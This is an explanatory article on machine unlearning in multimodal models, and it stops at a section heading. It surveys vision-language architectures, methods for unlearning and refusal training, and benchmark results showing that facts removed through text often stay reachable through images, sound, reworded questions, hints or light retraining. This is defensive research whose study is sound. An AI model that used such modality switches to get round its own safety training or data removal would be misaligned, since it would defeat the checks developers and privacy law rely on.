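# Whether knowledge removed from a multimodal model for text stays reachable through images and sound

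## How text, images and sound enter one model

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, images, speech or other sounds. Developers sometimes want a finished model to stop giving out something it learned in training, such as a private address or instructions for making a weapon. Retraining from the start without the unwanted data usually costs too much, so they either alter the trained model directly, which is called machine unlearning, or train it to refuse. They mostly do this with written text and often check the result with written text too, although users can also send photographs or recordings.

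In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which accepts images and text and answers in text, to stop stating where the singer Taylor Swift was born. They used written passages about her for the training. When asked about her by name, the model answered "I don't know the exact location." When given her photograph and asked where the person in it was born, it answered "West Reading," her birthplace in Pennsylvania. Two of the three other training methods they tried gave much the same result, while plain training on refusals also stopped the model from answering when given the photograph. This is a single case from a benchmark with 250 such subjects, but it shows that a model can withhold a fact when asked in text and still state it when given an image.

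### From a photograph to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own list of numbers, a vector, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each position draw on the vectors at other positions, and a further step transforms each vector separately. The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations, and the vector of activations that stands for an input at a given layer is that input's representation. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models, writes the whole task as one product:

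$$p(\text{text})=p(w_1)\times p(w_2\mid w_1)\times p(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)\times\cdots$$

Here $w_1$ is the first token, $w_2$ the second, and so on. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens before it. To generate text, it selects one, appends it and repeats.

Nothing in the layers requires the vectors to come from words, and this is what makes it possible to add images. LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, is dated by now, but researchers still run experiments on it because its design is so simple. An encoder called CLIP, a network that had already learned to match images with captions, takes a picture of 336 by 336 pixels. *Imp* (2024) traces what follows: the encoder produces a grid of 24 by 24 vectors, 576 in all, and a small two-layer network, the projector, converts each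 one to the length of a word vector. The system joins them to the vectors of the written question and feeds the combined sequence to the language model, here called the language backbone. The encoder has 24 layers and the backbone 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). In the notation of *CompoDistill* (2025), with $x_v$ for the image vectors, $x_t$ for the question and $y$ for the answer, the backbone computes the same kind of product, with one factor for each token $y_i$ of the answer:

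$$p(y)=\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_v,x_t,y_{<i})$$

So the singer's photograph enters the model as 576 vectors, followed by a few more for the words "the person in the image". Her name is not in the input. To answer correctly, the model has to connect her face to the facts it has stored about her, and a change that training has tied to her written name may not affect that connection.

The order of training also matters. The backbone of LLaVA-1.5 learned its language and most of its facts from text before it was connected to an image encoder. The developers then trained only the projector on 558,000 image-text pairs, followed by the projector and backbone together on 665,000 examples, while the encoder stayed fixed. These two stages took about a day on eight GPUs.

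### Other ways of joining images to text

InstructBLIP gives its backbone far fewer image vectors than LLaVA-1.5 does, 32 rather than 576. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a component called the Q-Former, which holds a fixed set of learned query vectors. These collect information from the encoder's output by cross-attention (attention from one set of vectors to another), and a linear projection passes the results to the backbone. InstructBLIP follows the earlier *BLIP-2* (2023) in using 32 queries whatever the size of the image. The user's instruction also goes into the Q-Former and influences what the queries extract. The encoder and backbone are both frozen, meaning that their weights don't change during training.

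A third design keeps image vectors out of the input sequence. *Flamingo* (2022) placed new cross-attention layers between the existing layers of a frozen language model. The text positions use information from the image through these new layers, each with a gate that starts closed so that the language model initially behaves exactly as before. *OBELICS* (2023) introduced IDEFICS, an open model of this type in sizes of 9 and 80 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 Vision also works this way, whereas most comparable open models add the image to the prompt as extra tokens. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) contrasts Llama 3.2 Vision with two models that add image tokens, and *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with another, Qwen2.5-VL.

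Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model. In the largest model, these layers add about 100 billion parameters to the original 405 billion. Meta kept the language model frozen during image training, so its performance on text alone could not change.

All these designs attach images to an existing language model. Newer models increasingly learn several modalities together, and researchers call these models native. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts models by how deeply the modalities mix. Late fusion assembles ready-made parts, and the paper gives LLaVA as an example. In mid-fusion, separate encoders feed a backbone built for several modalities; the paper puts Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 in this group. In early fusion, one transformer processes all modalities in a shared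 space from the start. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) explains that Chameleon does this by turning images and text into a single stream of discrete tokens. The survey also counts GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as native models.

"Native" is a loose label, though. An and colleagues count Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5 as native, yet both models still send images through a vision encoder. The paper's formal definition of mid-fusion also mentions cross-attention, which seems to include IDEFICS.

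There is some evidence that projector-based and native models process images differently. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) compares three models that use a pretrained encoder and projector with three native ones, on 10,000 image-text pairs. Zhu and Wu measured how far the image and text representations had moved from their starting state at every layer. In the projector models, the text representations changed early, while the image representations kept the encoder's structure for longer before changing. In the native models, the image representations began to change much sooner, alongside the text. If that pattern is general, the layer at which developers intervene could matter more in a LLaVA-style model than in a native one. But the six models also differ in their training data and procedures, as Zhu and Wu acknowledge, so architecture may not be the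 only cause.

Speech models divide along similar lines. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes models that use an encoder and projector to turn sound into continuous vectors for the backbone from models that convert it into discrete speech tokens, which the backbone processes like written ones. Meta's speech experiments with Llama 3 used the first design, with a speech module that produced one vector for every 80 milliseconds of sound and put it directly into the input sequence. Images entered Llama 3 through cross-attention instead, so a finding about one of these inputs may not apply to the other.

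To create training data for spoken dialogue, Meta's developers gave transcripts of spoken prompts to the text model and used its written replies as the target answers. In effect, this trained the speech module to make the backbone answer a spoken prompt as it would answer the same words in writing, which presumably included refusing some prompts.

### How developers make a model forget or refuse

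Ordinary training lowers a loss, $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is small when the model with weights $\theta$ gives a high probability to the desired answer $y$ to an input $x$. Gradient ascent applies the same procedure in reverse. On the forget set, the data whose influence is to go, it pushes the loss up and so makes the old answer less likely. The trouble is that this loss has no upper limit, and a model pushed too far stops producing sensible text at all. Liu's speech experiments used very small learning rates to avoid such a collapse. Developers therefore usually balance two aims, which Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, write as

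$$\min_\theta\; F_{\text{forget}}(\theta;D_f)+\lambda\,F_{\text{retain}}(\theta;D_r)$$

$D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set, on which the model's behavior should stay the same, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Refusal training is simpler. Developers pair each unwanted question with a reply such as "I don't know" and train on the pairs in the ordinary way. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two answers to each question, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the training:

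$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. What the model learns depends heavily on the preferred answer. In Liu's version of DPO, that answer is a refusal, so the model learns to decline. Liu, Chen and colleagues used a fluent falsehood, so their model learns to misstate the fact.

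Negative preference optimisation (NPO) drops the preferred answer and keeps only the pressure against the unwanted one, $y_f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_f\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_f\mid x)}\right)$$

Unlike gradient ascent, this pressure fades once the answer has become much less likely than it was in the frozen copy.

Studies often combine several unlearning objectives. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) add three loss terms: gradient ascent on harmful answers, training towards a fixed refusal, and a penalty for departing from the original model on harmless inputs. They give the refusal term twice the weight of the ascent term. A refusal after such training does not by itself show whether the model has lost the knowledge or only learned to refuse.

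Safety training with human feedback aims at whole classes of request instead of a list of facts. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements as a score $r$, and the developers train the main model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The second term again penalises drift from the starting model. DPO can replace this two-step procedure, and Meta used it to train the image components of Llama 3 on preferences. Meta made some of the rejected answers by having a language model insert small mistakes, such as a changed object or number, so those pairs trained the model to be accurate about images and had little to do with refusing.

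Any of these methods can update all the weights or only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 16 means learning about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Liu trained 0.14 percent of the model's parameters in this way, counting the speech projector.

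On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that full training lowered accuracy on the targeted facts by 3.8 to 13.2 points more than LoRA did, but it also lowered accuracy on facts the model was supposed to keep by 5.3 to 9.1 points more. LoRA lets experimenters change one part of a model at a time. Balaji and colleagues attached it separately to the encoder, the connecting part and the backbone to find out where a change has to happen for it to carry over.

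### Why the training material is mostly text

The usual explanation is the labour involved. Balaji and colleagues assume that a provider has harmful examples in only one modality, because matched sets of harmful text and images take too much work to build. The study behind the Taylor Swift example partly supports this. A language model could turn database entries into thousands of training passages, but the pictures took more effort. For each subject, the researchers needed two images that both model families tested could recognise, and human reviewers checked that each image matched its subject.

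The explanation works less well for requests that keep their wording and change only their form. A program can easily print a harmful question as an image, and Liu produced 2,000 recordings of private questions by running written ones through a speech synthesiser. Material in which a picture or sound replaces the words, as the singer's photograph did, is harder to make. Researchers can still draw on public collections of harmful image-and-text prompts, and Balaji and colleagues took 1,500 training examples from one. Other material, such as child sexual abuse images, is illegal to possess. Meta scanned its training images for such material and also removed image-text pairs with other sexual or violent content. This keeps the pictures out of the training data but doesn't train the model to refuse requests about them.

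Habit and convenience probably matter too. A language backbone usually gets its safety training before an encoder is added, and developers can carry that training over. When Meta fine-tuned its image model, it swapped in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 and froze its weights. Those weights still held any refusals the model had learned from text, but only the encoder and the cross-attention layers could learn how images should trigger them.

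## What it means for knowledge to be removed

To tell a lost fact from a withheld one, researchers imagine a second model, trained from the start on everything except the forget set, and ask whether the unlearned model behaves like it. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the difference over $m$ test inputs:

$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\|\text{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i)-\text{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i)\right\|_2^2$$

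Here $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model, $\theta_r$ is the retrained one, and $\text{Pred}$ stands for their predictions. Knowledge is removed in the strict sense if the distance between these predictions stays below some small tolerance.

Retraining a model without certain information doesn't guarantee that it will never output that information. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that a model retrained without any mention of a phone number might still generate it, because the model has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Developers also have to decide what to leave out, and one who drops every copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still keep photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Blocking an output leaves the weights unchanged, so it probably won't satisfy a law that requires the data itself to be removed.

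There may be no single retrained model for unlearning to match. Yu and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen text models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to each. The models diverged within a few steps, and the loss in mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percent between orders. For a simplified linear model, they proved that such differences grow exponentially with the number of gradient-ascent steps, so two models with different histories cannot both match one target. The proof covers methods that use only the forget set, not the many that add a retain term. Still, most vision-language models learn in stages, language first and images later, so the problem seems likely to affect them too.

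A model retrained without the data is still the best available standard for removal, and suppression doesn't meet it. A suppressed model stops giving an answer, but the knowledge remains and a different question can bring it out. A refusal can result from either suppression or real loss. Lost access is narrower. The model no longer connects a photograph with its stored knowledge about the person in it, but it still answers when someone types the name.

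### One fact and every way of asking for it

A fact can be written as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (Taylor Swift, place of birth, West Reading). Many queries pick out this one fact. A user can type the question, read it aloud, or attach a photograph and ask where the person in it was born. The user can also reverse the question and ask which singer comes from West Reading. If $Q$ is the set of all such queries and $a_q$ is the answer that query $q$ asks for, removal requires

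$$p_{\theta_u}(a_q\mid q)\approx p_{\theta_r}(a_q\mid q)\quad\text{for every } q\in Q$$

Every query that picks out the removed fact, in any modality, should fail as often as it does with the retrained model. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, trained reference models that never saw the forget set, which consisted of multiple-choice questions about images. In their main experiments, these models still answered 77 to 82 percent of the forget questions correctly, because they could work out many of the answers from other knowledge. An unlearned model that scored 40 percent on the same questions would be avoiding the right answers or damaged, and its lower score would not mean it had forgotten more thoroughly. Even a model with no knowledge at all gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right by guessing, so a score near zero needs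 some explanation other than ignorance.

No test can cover all of $Q$, so failed queries can only make removal more plausible, while a single successful one disproves it. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can VLMs Truly Forget?*, adopt what they call a behaviorist definition, under which forgetting succeeds only if no variant of a question in their test reveals the target. The result therefore depends on which variants the test includes. Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the Taylor Swift example, found that testing only in the modality used for training can overestimate forgetting.

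### Three targets and three kinds of request

The condition above applies to removing a fact about an entity. Developers may instead want to remove the model's ability to recognise an entity, such as a face or a logo. The model then has to fail only on queries that show the entity, and it can keep what it knows about the entity when the name is typed.

A behavior, such as helping with a harmful request, fits the scheme badly because it has no single subject or answer, and no obvious set of training documents whose absence would prevent it. Bogen and colleagues note that removal works on discrete pieces of data and cannot single out a general ability that a model has built from many sources, such as how to make a toxic molecule. Researchers therefore measure a behavior by the share of harmful requests the model answers and the share of harmless ones it refuses, usually using automatic judges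 that make errors of their own. Consistent refusal counts as success when the target is a behavior, but it is weak evidence that a fact has been removed.

Requests also differ in how they identify their subject. A transcribed request keeps the words of a text question but presents them as an image or sound, such as a photograph of the written question "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" or the same question spoken aloud. A model that can read the image or follow the speech still gets the tower's name. A depicted request might show a photograph of the tower and ask, "How tall is this?", so the model has to recognise the tower before it can use anything it knows about it.

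The meaning of a composed request is clear only when its parts are combined. Suppose a user uploads a picture of a biscuit packet that lists peanuts, adds a voice message in which a guest mentions an allergy, and types, "Can I serve these tonight?" A reader needs all three parts to see that the user is asking whether the biscuits would hurt the guest. Harmful composed requests have the same structure, so a filter that checks each part separately may pass every part.

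If developers remove only the ability to recognise the tower, the depicted request should fail, while the transcribed one may work exactly as before.

### A lost face and a kept biography

A model can stop recognising someone's face but still recite their biography when given the name. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) produced such models in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*. They tested nine unlearning methods on 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, using images that were not used in the unlearning. One method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on the data to be forgotten towards a random vector. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it lowered accuracy on single-choice questions with an image from 88.8 to 2.5 percent. When the question named the subject in text, accuracy fell only from 86.3 to 83.9 percent.

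This result looks like success if the goal was to remove recognition of the face, but it is a clear failure if the facts were the target. Even the success is a little suspicious, because a model that had never seen the face should guess, and guessing among a few options would score well above 2.5 percent. This model either avoids the right option or produces no usable answer.

*MMUNLEARNER* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) defines multimodal unlearning as erasing the visual patterns tied to an entity while leaving the textual knowledge in the language backbone alone. The model should fail to recognise the entity in images, but still answer typed questions about it and answer other image questions as before. The goal is for the model to behave as if it had never encountered the related images during visual training. This is still the retraining standard, but with a smaller forget set that includes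 the images of the entity and excludes the text about it.

Their method computes two scores for each weight, one for how strongly it affects the loss on the images to be forgotten and one for everything to be kept, including text about the same person. For a given dataset, the score is the squared gradient of the loss. The method applies gradient ascent only to weights whose forget score is at least as large as their keep score:

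$$\mathbf{m}=\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{(\nabla\mathcal{L}^{T})^2}{(\nabla\mathcal{L}^{P})^2}\geq 1\right]$$

$T$ is the data to forget, $P$ is the data to preserve, and $\mathbf{m}$ is a mask of ones and zeros over the weights. Huo and colleagues tested this on MLLMU-Bench, which contains portraits and profiles of invented people. On LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on questions about the forgotten people fell from 45.8 to 31.2 percent for image questions and from 38.4 to 34.2 percent for text questions. Plain gradient ascent on the same images lowered the text score more than the image score, by 5.9 points compared with 2.6. Training on images can evidently damage a model's textual knowledge while leaving recognition mostly intact.

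Removing a model's ability to recognize people in images, while keeping what it can say about them in text, is the right goal when the recognition itself is harmful. An assistant that identifies strangers from snapshots threatens their privacy even if every fact it then gives is public, but it can reasonably keep answering typed questions about a head of state. Removing recognition alone doesn't protect information that nobody should get from the model, such as a home address, because a user who knows the person's name can type it instead.

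Even when the link to the picture is the right target, a low score on the picture may not mean that the link is gone. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much a model leaked about a subject when shown the right image, a shuffled one and a blank one. Before the edit, the leakage scores were 50.3, 22.5 and 15.5 percent. The edit lowered the score for the right image by 42.9 points, but the other two by only 3.6 and 2.3 points. The paper takes this as evidence that the edit is specific to the visual route, which seems fair. But subtracting these drops shows that the edited model leaks less with the right image (about 7 percent) than with a shuffled one (about 19 percent). If the picture had become unfamiliar to the model, the two scores should be close. The model seems to still recognize the target image and to respond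 by withholding information.

### Direct questions and roundabout ones

If a model refuses to say where the singer was born but answers "Pennsylvania" when asked which state her birthplace is in, then by the consistency condition it has not lost the fact, unless it had stored her home state separately. That exception shows how hard it is to say where a fact ends. Developers who delete the town also have to decide whether to delete the state, the neighbors and the local school.

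Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, tested roundabout questions systematically. They trained vision-language models on profiles of 60 invented people, made them unlearn five of those people, and then asked 4,860 questions that had not been used in training or unlearning. Some questions asked directly for an attribute, while others combined clues, such as a reference to someone related to the target. On Qwen3-VL-4B, one unlearning method, a version of MMUnlearner that changes only the language weights, cut the success rate on direct questions about the five people from 98.6 to 44.8 percent, but the rate on combined-clue questions rose from 71.1 to 75.6 percent. Before learning the profiles, the same model had scored 24.4 percent on the combined-clue questions, so guessing explains little of the result.

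The same method left the 8-billion-parameter version with scores of 14.3 percent on direct questions and 33.3 percent on combined ones. Sun and colleagues count this as the same pattern, but the model had scored 28.9 percent on the combined questions before it learned anything about these people, so most of the knowledge those questions draw on seems to have gone. Reversed questions give stronger evidence that some knowledge remained. Among facts the model had known in both directions, it afterwards answered 4 percent correctly when asked for a person's attribute and 60 percent when asked whose attribute it was.

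Sun and colleagues connect these tests to European data protection law, which defines personal data by whether someone can be identified from it. Under that definition, a model that no longer gives a person's address but can still work out who lives there has not met an erasure request. It is unclear whether a court would agree, and Bogen and colleagues note that how the right to erasure applies to trained models is still debated.

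### Facts the model never knew

A model that never learned a fact passes every test of forgetting it, which can undermine an unlearning experiment. Khan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on MLLMU-Bench, after which it answered only 18.9 percent of the questions about the material to be forgotten correctly, compared with 6.2 percent for a reference model that had not seen that material. This left less than 13 percentage points for any unlearning method to remove, and with about 100 questions, differences between methods would be hard to distinguish from chance, so they excluded the benchmark from their main analysis. Huo and colleagues used the same benchmark with its official training code and started from higher scores, so the objection applies less directly to their results.

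A related mistake is to treat a model's poor performance as evidence of forgetting. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking identified celebrities correctly in only 28.7 percent of four-choice questions before any unlearning, while the ordinary version of the model scored 95.3 percent. The low score reflects trouble with the test format more than any lack of knowledge about celebrities. Someone who had not tested the model before unlearning would see a similar score afterward as excellent unlearning.

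Researchers can avoid both problems by teaching a model invented facts and checking that it has learned them. They can then also train a proper reference model without those facts, which is hardly possible for knowledge from the original training. But this setup is less realistic. Chew and colleagues compared the unlearning of real people and landmarks with that of invented ones under identical settings. The newly taught knowledge was lost within the first pass over the data, while knowledge from the original training disappeared much more slowly. The experiments with the best reference models may therefore also make unlearning look easiest.

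### Low scores with the knowledge intact

Tan and colleagues give the simplest demonstration that a model can seem to have forgotten something it still knows, because they changed none of the model's weights. Their benchmark, VLM-UnBench, tests whether instructions alone can make a model forget. They gave 13 model configurations four-choice questions about objects, scenes, attributes, faces and logos from seven image datasets. In the realistic condition, the prompt lists the forbidden concepts and tells the model not to identify them. In the most extreme condition, the prompt names what is in the picture and tells the model to choose a different option.

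Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct recognized 95.3 percent of the celebrity faces without any instruction, 94.7 percent with the realistic instruction, and 0.7 percent with the extreme one. The weights didn't change, so the whole drop is suppression. Realistic instructions had more effect on other subjects. The same model's accuracy fell from 80.0 to 59.2 percent on aerial scenes, and from 48.0 to about 24 percent, roughly chance, on colors. With a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, the realistic instruction instead raised accuracy on celebrities from 70 to 90 percent, perhaps because the list of forbidden names served as a hint.

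These results do not cover methods that change the weights. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested thirteen such methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 500 photographs of each of ten celebrities. The model had to forget three of the celebrities and still recognize the other seven. After unlearning, they again asked the model to name the person pictured, with and without a hint that described the person without identifying them. For the football manager Alex Ferguson, the hint was "He is a veteran football coach known for leading competitive teams." They also asked yes-or-no questions about whether the picture showed a particular person. The table gives results for the original model and five of the methods, as percentages of test images.

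| Method | Forgotten face not named | Not named, with hint | Not confirmed in yes-or-no question | Retained face still named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.7 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 81.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| SLUG (selected weights) | 95.7 | 67.3 | 11.3 | 21.3 |
| RAZOR (image encoder) | 94.0 | 85.0 | 7.0 | 40.3 |
| MMUnlearner (selected weights) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 59.0 | 86.9 |
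| HFRU (image encoder) | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.0 | 99.1 |

Gradient ascent passed every test of forgetting because it had wrecked the model. SLUG and RAZOR stopped the model from naming the faces, but it could still confirm who they were in yes-or-no questions. This suggests that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, though a model that answered yes to everything would get similar scores. The hint brought back a good part of what SLUG had hidden, but it also raised the original model's score by about 12 points, so some of the gain came from making a hard question easier. HFRU did well on all these measures, and MMUnlearner did well on all but the yes-or-no questions.

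Lin and colleagues then trained the unlearned models further on photographs of the forgotten people, using the original model's answers as labels. Training on 1 percent of that data, which would be about a dozen pictures, reversed more than 80 percent of SLUG's forgetting. MMUnlearner's forgetting held until they used about half of the data. Relearning from a dozen pictures is hard to explain unless some of the knowledge had survived, but the study did not include a model that had never known the faces for comparison.

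Further training on up to 1,000 unrelated images did not bring the names back. It mostly harmed the model's recognition of the faces it was meant to keep. However, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that in text-only models, harmless training text restored forgotten answers when its sentences had the same form as the forgotten ones, and did so more effectively than text on the same topic. Unrelated pictures may therefore be a weak test, and pictures paired with similarly worded questions might have been more effective.

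Different measurements of removal also give conflicting results. *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) scored 36 unlearned LLaVA models with five standard metrics and compared the rankings. Average agreement was 0.086, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Accuracy on the forget set and distance from the retrained model's activations tended to rank the methods in opposite orders, with an agreement of −0.26. One of the three benchmarks was MLLMU-Bench, so some of the disagreement may come from facts the models had barely learned.

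The larger validity-gated analysis by Khan and colleagues left that benchmark out and covered 234 unlearned models, made with six methods at three learning rates. Of these, 170 still performed acceptably on the retained data. Among those 170, 78 percent were closer than the original model to the retrained reference in accuracy on the forget and retain sets, but 94 percent were further from it in activations. Matching a retrained model's scores clearly does not mean matching the model itself, although any large edit shifts activations, and a shift does not prove that a fact is still there.

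A behavioral test in the same study gives stronger evidence. Khan and colleagues trained LLaVA with the answer options in several orders, so that it would learn the content of an answer instead of its position, and then applied unlearning. Next, they rearranged the options in the forget questions that the unlearned models got wrong. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the models answered 25 percent of these correctly in every other order, compared with 6 percent for the retrained reference. On a second benchmark, MMBench, there was no real difference (9 and 7 percent). Only the order of the options changed, so paraphrased questions or new images might have recovered more.

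## Facts removed in one modality and asked for in another

A direct test of whether unlearning carries over between modalities needs two versions of the training material and two of the questions. One version names the subject and the other shows it, and they are otherwise identical. UNLINK-VL, the benchmark behind the Taylor Swift example, was published by Liu and colleagues in August 2026 and includes both versions of each.

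### One fact in four combinations

Liu and colleagues started with people, landmarks, organizations, countries, films, albums and games. They kept only subjects that both Qwen3-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision could recognize from the name alone and from a picture alone. This left 250 subjects to forget, plus 500 related ones that passed the same check and served as the retain set.

The facts came from Wikidata, a public database of simple statements. GPT-4o turned each fact into a short question that names the subject, and the researchers paired it with a version that has the same relation and answer but shows the subject in an attached image instead of naming it. The training passages also come in both versions. Each subject has two pictures, one for training and one for testing, so a model cannot pass the test just by having learned to react to one image.

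Liu and colleagues trained models to unlearn facts using either text or images, then tested each model with both, giving four combinations. They used gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and refusal training, applying each method once to all the weights and once with LoRA, and asked every model 11,906 questions about the forgotten subjects. They tested both model families, and the figures below are for Qwen3-VL.

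### How much of the change carries over

Take full-parameter NPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. Before unlearning, this model answered 85.1 percent of the text questions and 82.6 percent of the image questions correctly. Because the starting points differ, the fair comparison is between relative drops:

$$\Delta_{a\to b}=\frac{A_b-A_{a\to b}}{A_b}$$

$A_b$ is the original accuracy on questions in modality $b$, and $A_{a\to b}$ is the accuracy on the same questions after unlearning in modality $a$. Text-based unlearning cut accuracy to 49.8 percent on text questions and to 71.0 percent on image questions:

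$$\Delta_{T\to T}=\frac{85.1-49.8}{85.1}=41.5\%\qquad \Delta_{T\to I}=\frac{82.6-71.0}{82.6}=14.0\%$$

The transfer penalty is the relative drop in accuracy in the training modality minus the relative drop in the other modality, here 27.4 points before rounding. Image-based unlearning cut image accuracy to 45.2 percent and text accuracy to 62.9 percent. These are relative drops of 45.3 and 26.1 percent, so the penalty for image-based unlearning is 19.2 points.

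Over all eight combinations of method and update type, the penalty averaged 21.2 points from text to images and 12.2 points from images to text. The penalty's drawback is that it grows with the strength of the unlearning, so a method that changed nothing would have a penalty of zero. Dividing the second drop by the first avoids this and gives the share of the effect that carried over. In the table, the accuracies are percentages of questions about the forgotten subjects, and the shares are calculated from them.

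| Method | Text unlearning: text questions | Text unlearning: image questions | Share carried over | Image unlearning: image questions | Image unlearning: text questions | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1 | 82.6 | – | 82.6 | 85.1 | – |
| Gradient ascent, full | 55.1 | 74.2 | 29% | 52.4 | 66.8 | 59% |
| Gradient ascent, LoRA | 67.2 | 79.0 | 21% | 65.3 | 73.5 | 65% |
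| DPO, full | 58.9 | 75.8 | 27% | 56.0 | 68.4 | 61% |
| DPO, LoRA | 68.5 | 79.6 | 19% | 67.1 | 74.6 | 66% |
| NPO, full | 49.8 | 71.0 | 34% | 45.2 | 62.9 | 58% |
| NPO, LoRA | 62.0 | 75.4 | 32% | 58.4 | 69.2 | 64% |
| Refusal training, full | 52.9 | 72.6 | 32% | 48.8 | 64.3 | 60% |
| Refusal training, LoRA | 63.8 | 76.8 | 28% | 60.5 | 70.8 | 63% |

About a fifth to a third of the effect of text-based unlearning reached the image questions. When the unlearning was image-based, about three fifths of the effect reached the text questions, whichever method was used. From text to images, full-parameter NPO has both the largest penalty and the largest share carried over, so ranking methods by the penalty alone would be misleading.

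Even the effect that did carry over to image questions may not be targeted forgetting. After text-based NPO on all weights, accuracy on image questions about the retained subjects fell from 80.8 to 68.9 percent, a relative drop of 14.7 percent, slightly more than the 14.0 percent for the forgotten subjects. With gradient ascent, the retained subjects lost about twice as much as the forgotten ones. With DPO, NPO and refusal training, the two drops stayed within about three points of each other. Unlearning on text therefore had almost no targeted effect on image questions, and most of the apparent transfer was damage that also affected related knowledge.

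Image-based training had a more selective effect on text. After image-based NPO, text accuracy fell by 26.1 percent for the forgotten subjects and by 15.2 percent for the retained ones. Liu and colleagues chose the retained subjects because they were related to the forgotten ones, so some of the 15.2 percent drop may be limited to related subjects.

### Other wordings, longer routes and a larger model

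Rephrasing a question recovered much less knowledge than replacing the name with a picture. After text-based NPO, the model answered 55.6 percent of reworded text questions, down from 82.0 percent before. This is a relative drop of 32.2 percent, compared with 41.5 percent for the original wording and 14.0 percent for images. The unlearning evidently generalizes better across wordings than across modalities, so a developer who tests only with paraphrases will miss the larger gap.

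The benchmark also has 3,398 two-step questions, which ask for a fact about a second entity linked to the subject. The question about the singer's home state would be an example. Text-based NPO lowered accuracy from 69.7 to 53.1 percent on the typed versions, but only from 66.9 to 61.8 percent on the image versions. The model may have stored some of the final answers separately or guessed them, so the typed result alone doesn't prove much. The image result adds to the evidence that the model can still get from the subject to the second entity when given a picture.

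Making the model larger hardly changed the pattern. Liu and colleagues repeated the LoRA runs on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, where the penalties were 14.0 to 16.2 points from text to images and 6.3 to 10.3 points from images to text. For NPO, the share carried over was 34 percent from text to images and 62 percent from images to text, compared with 32 and 64 percent on the smaller model.

Removal worked better in the reverse direction for the Taylor Swift example. When the training passages referred to "the person in the picture" and came with her photograph, none of the eight trained versions gave her birthplace, whether the question used her photograph or her name. Removal was less complete on average, since the model trained on images with full-parameter NPO still answered 62.9 percent of text questions. The NPO model answered the typed question about Swift with "I cannot provide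 the exact town," which a model might say if it still stored the town but did not output it. The version trained by gradient ascent with LoRA answered "Philadelphia," the wrong city in the right state.

### A lost fact or a lost face

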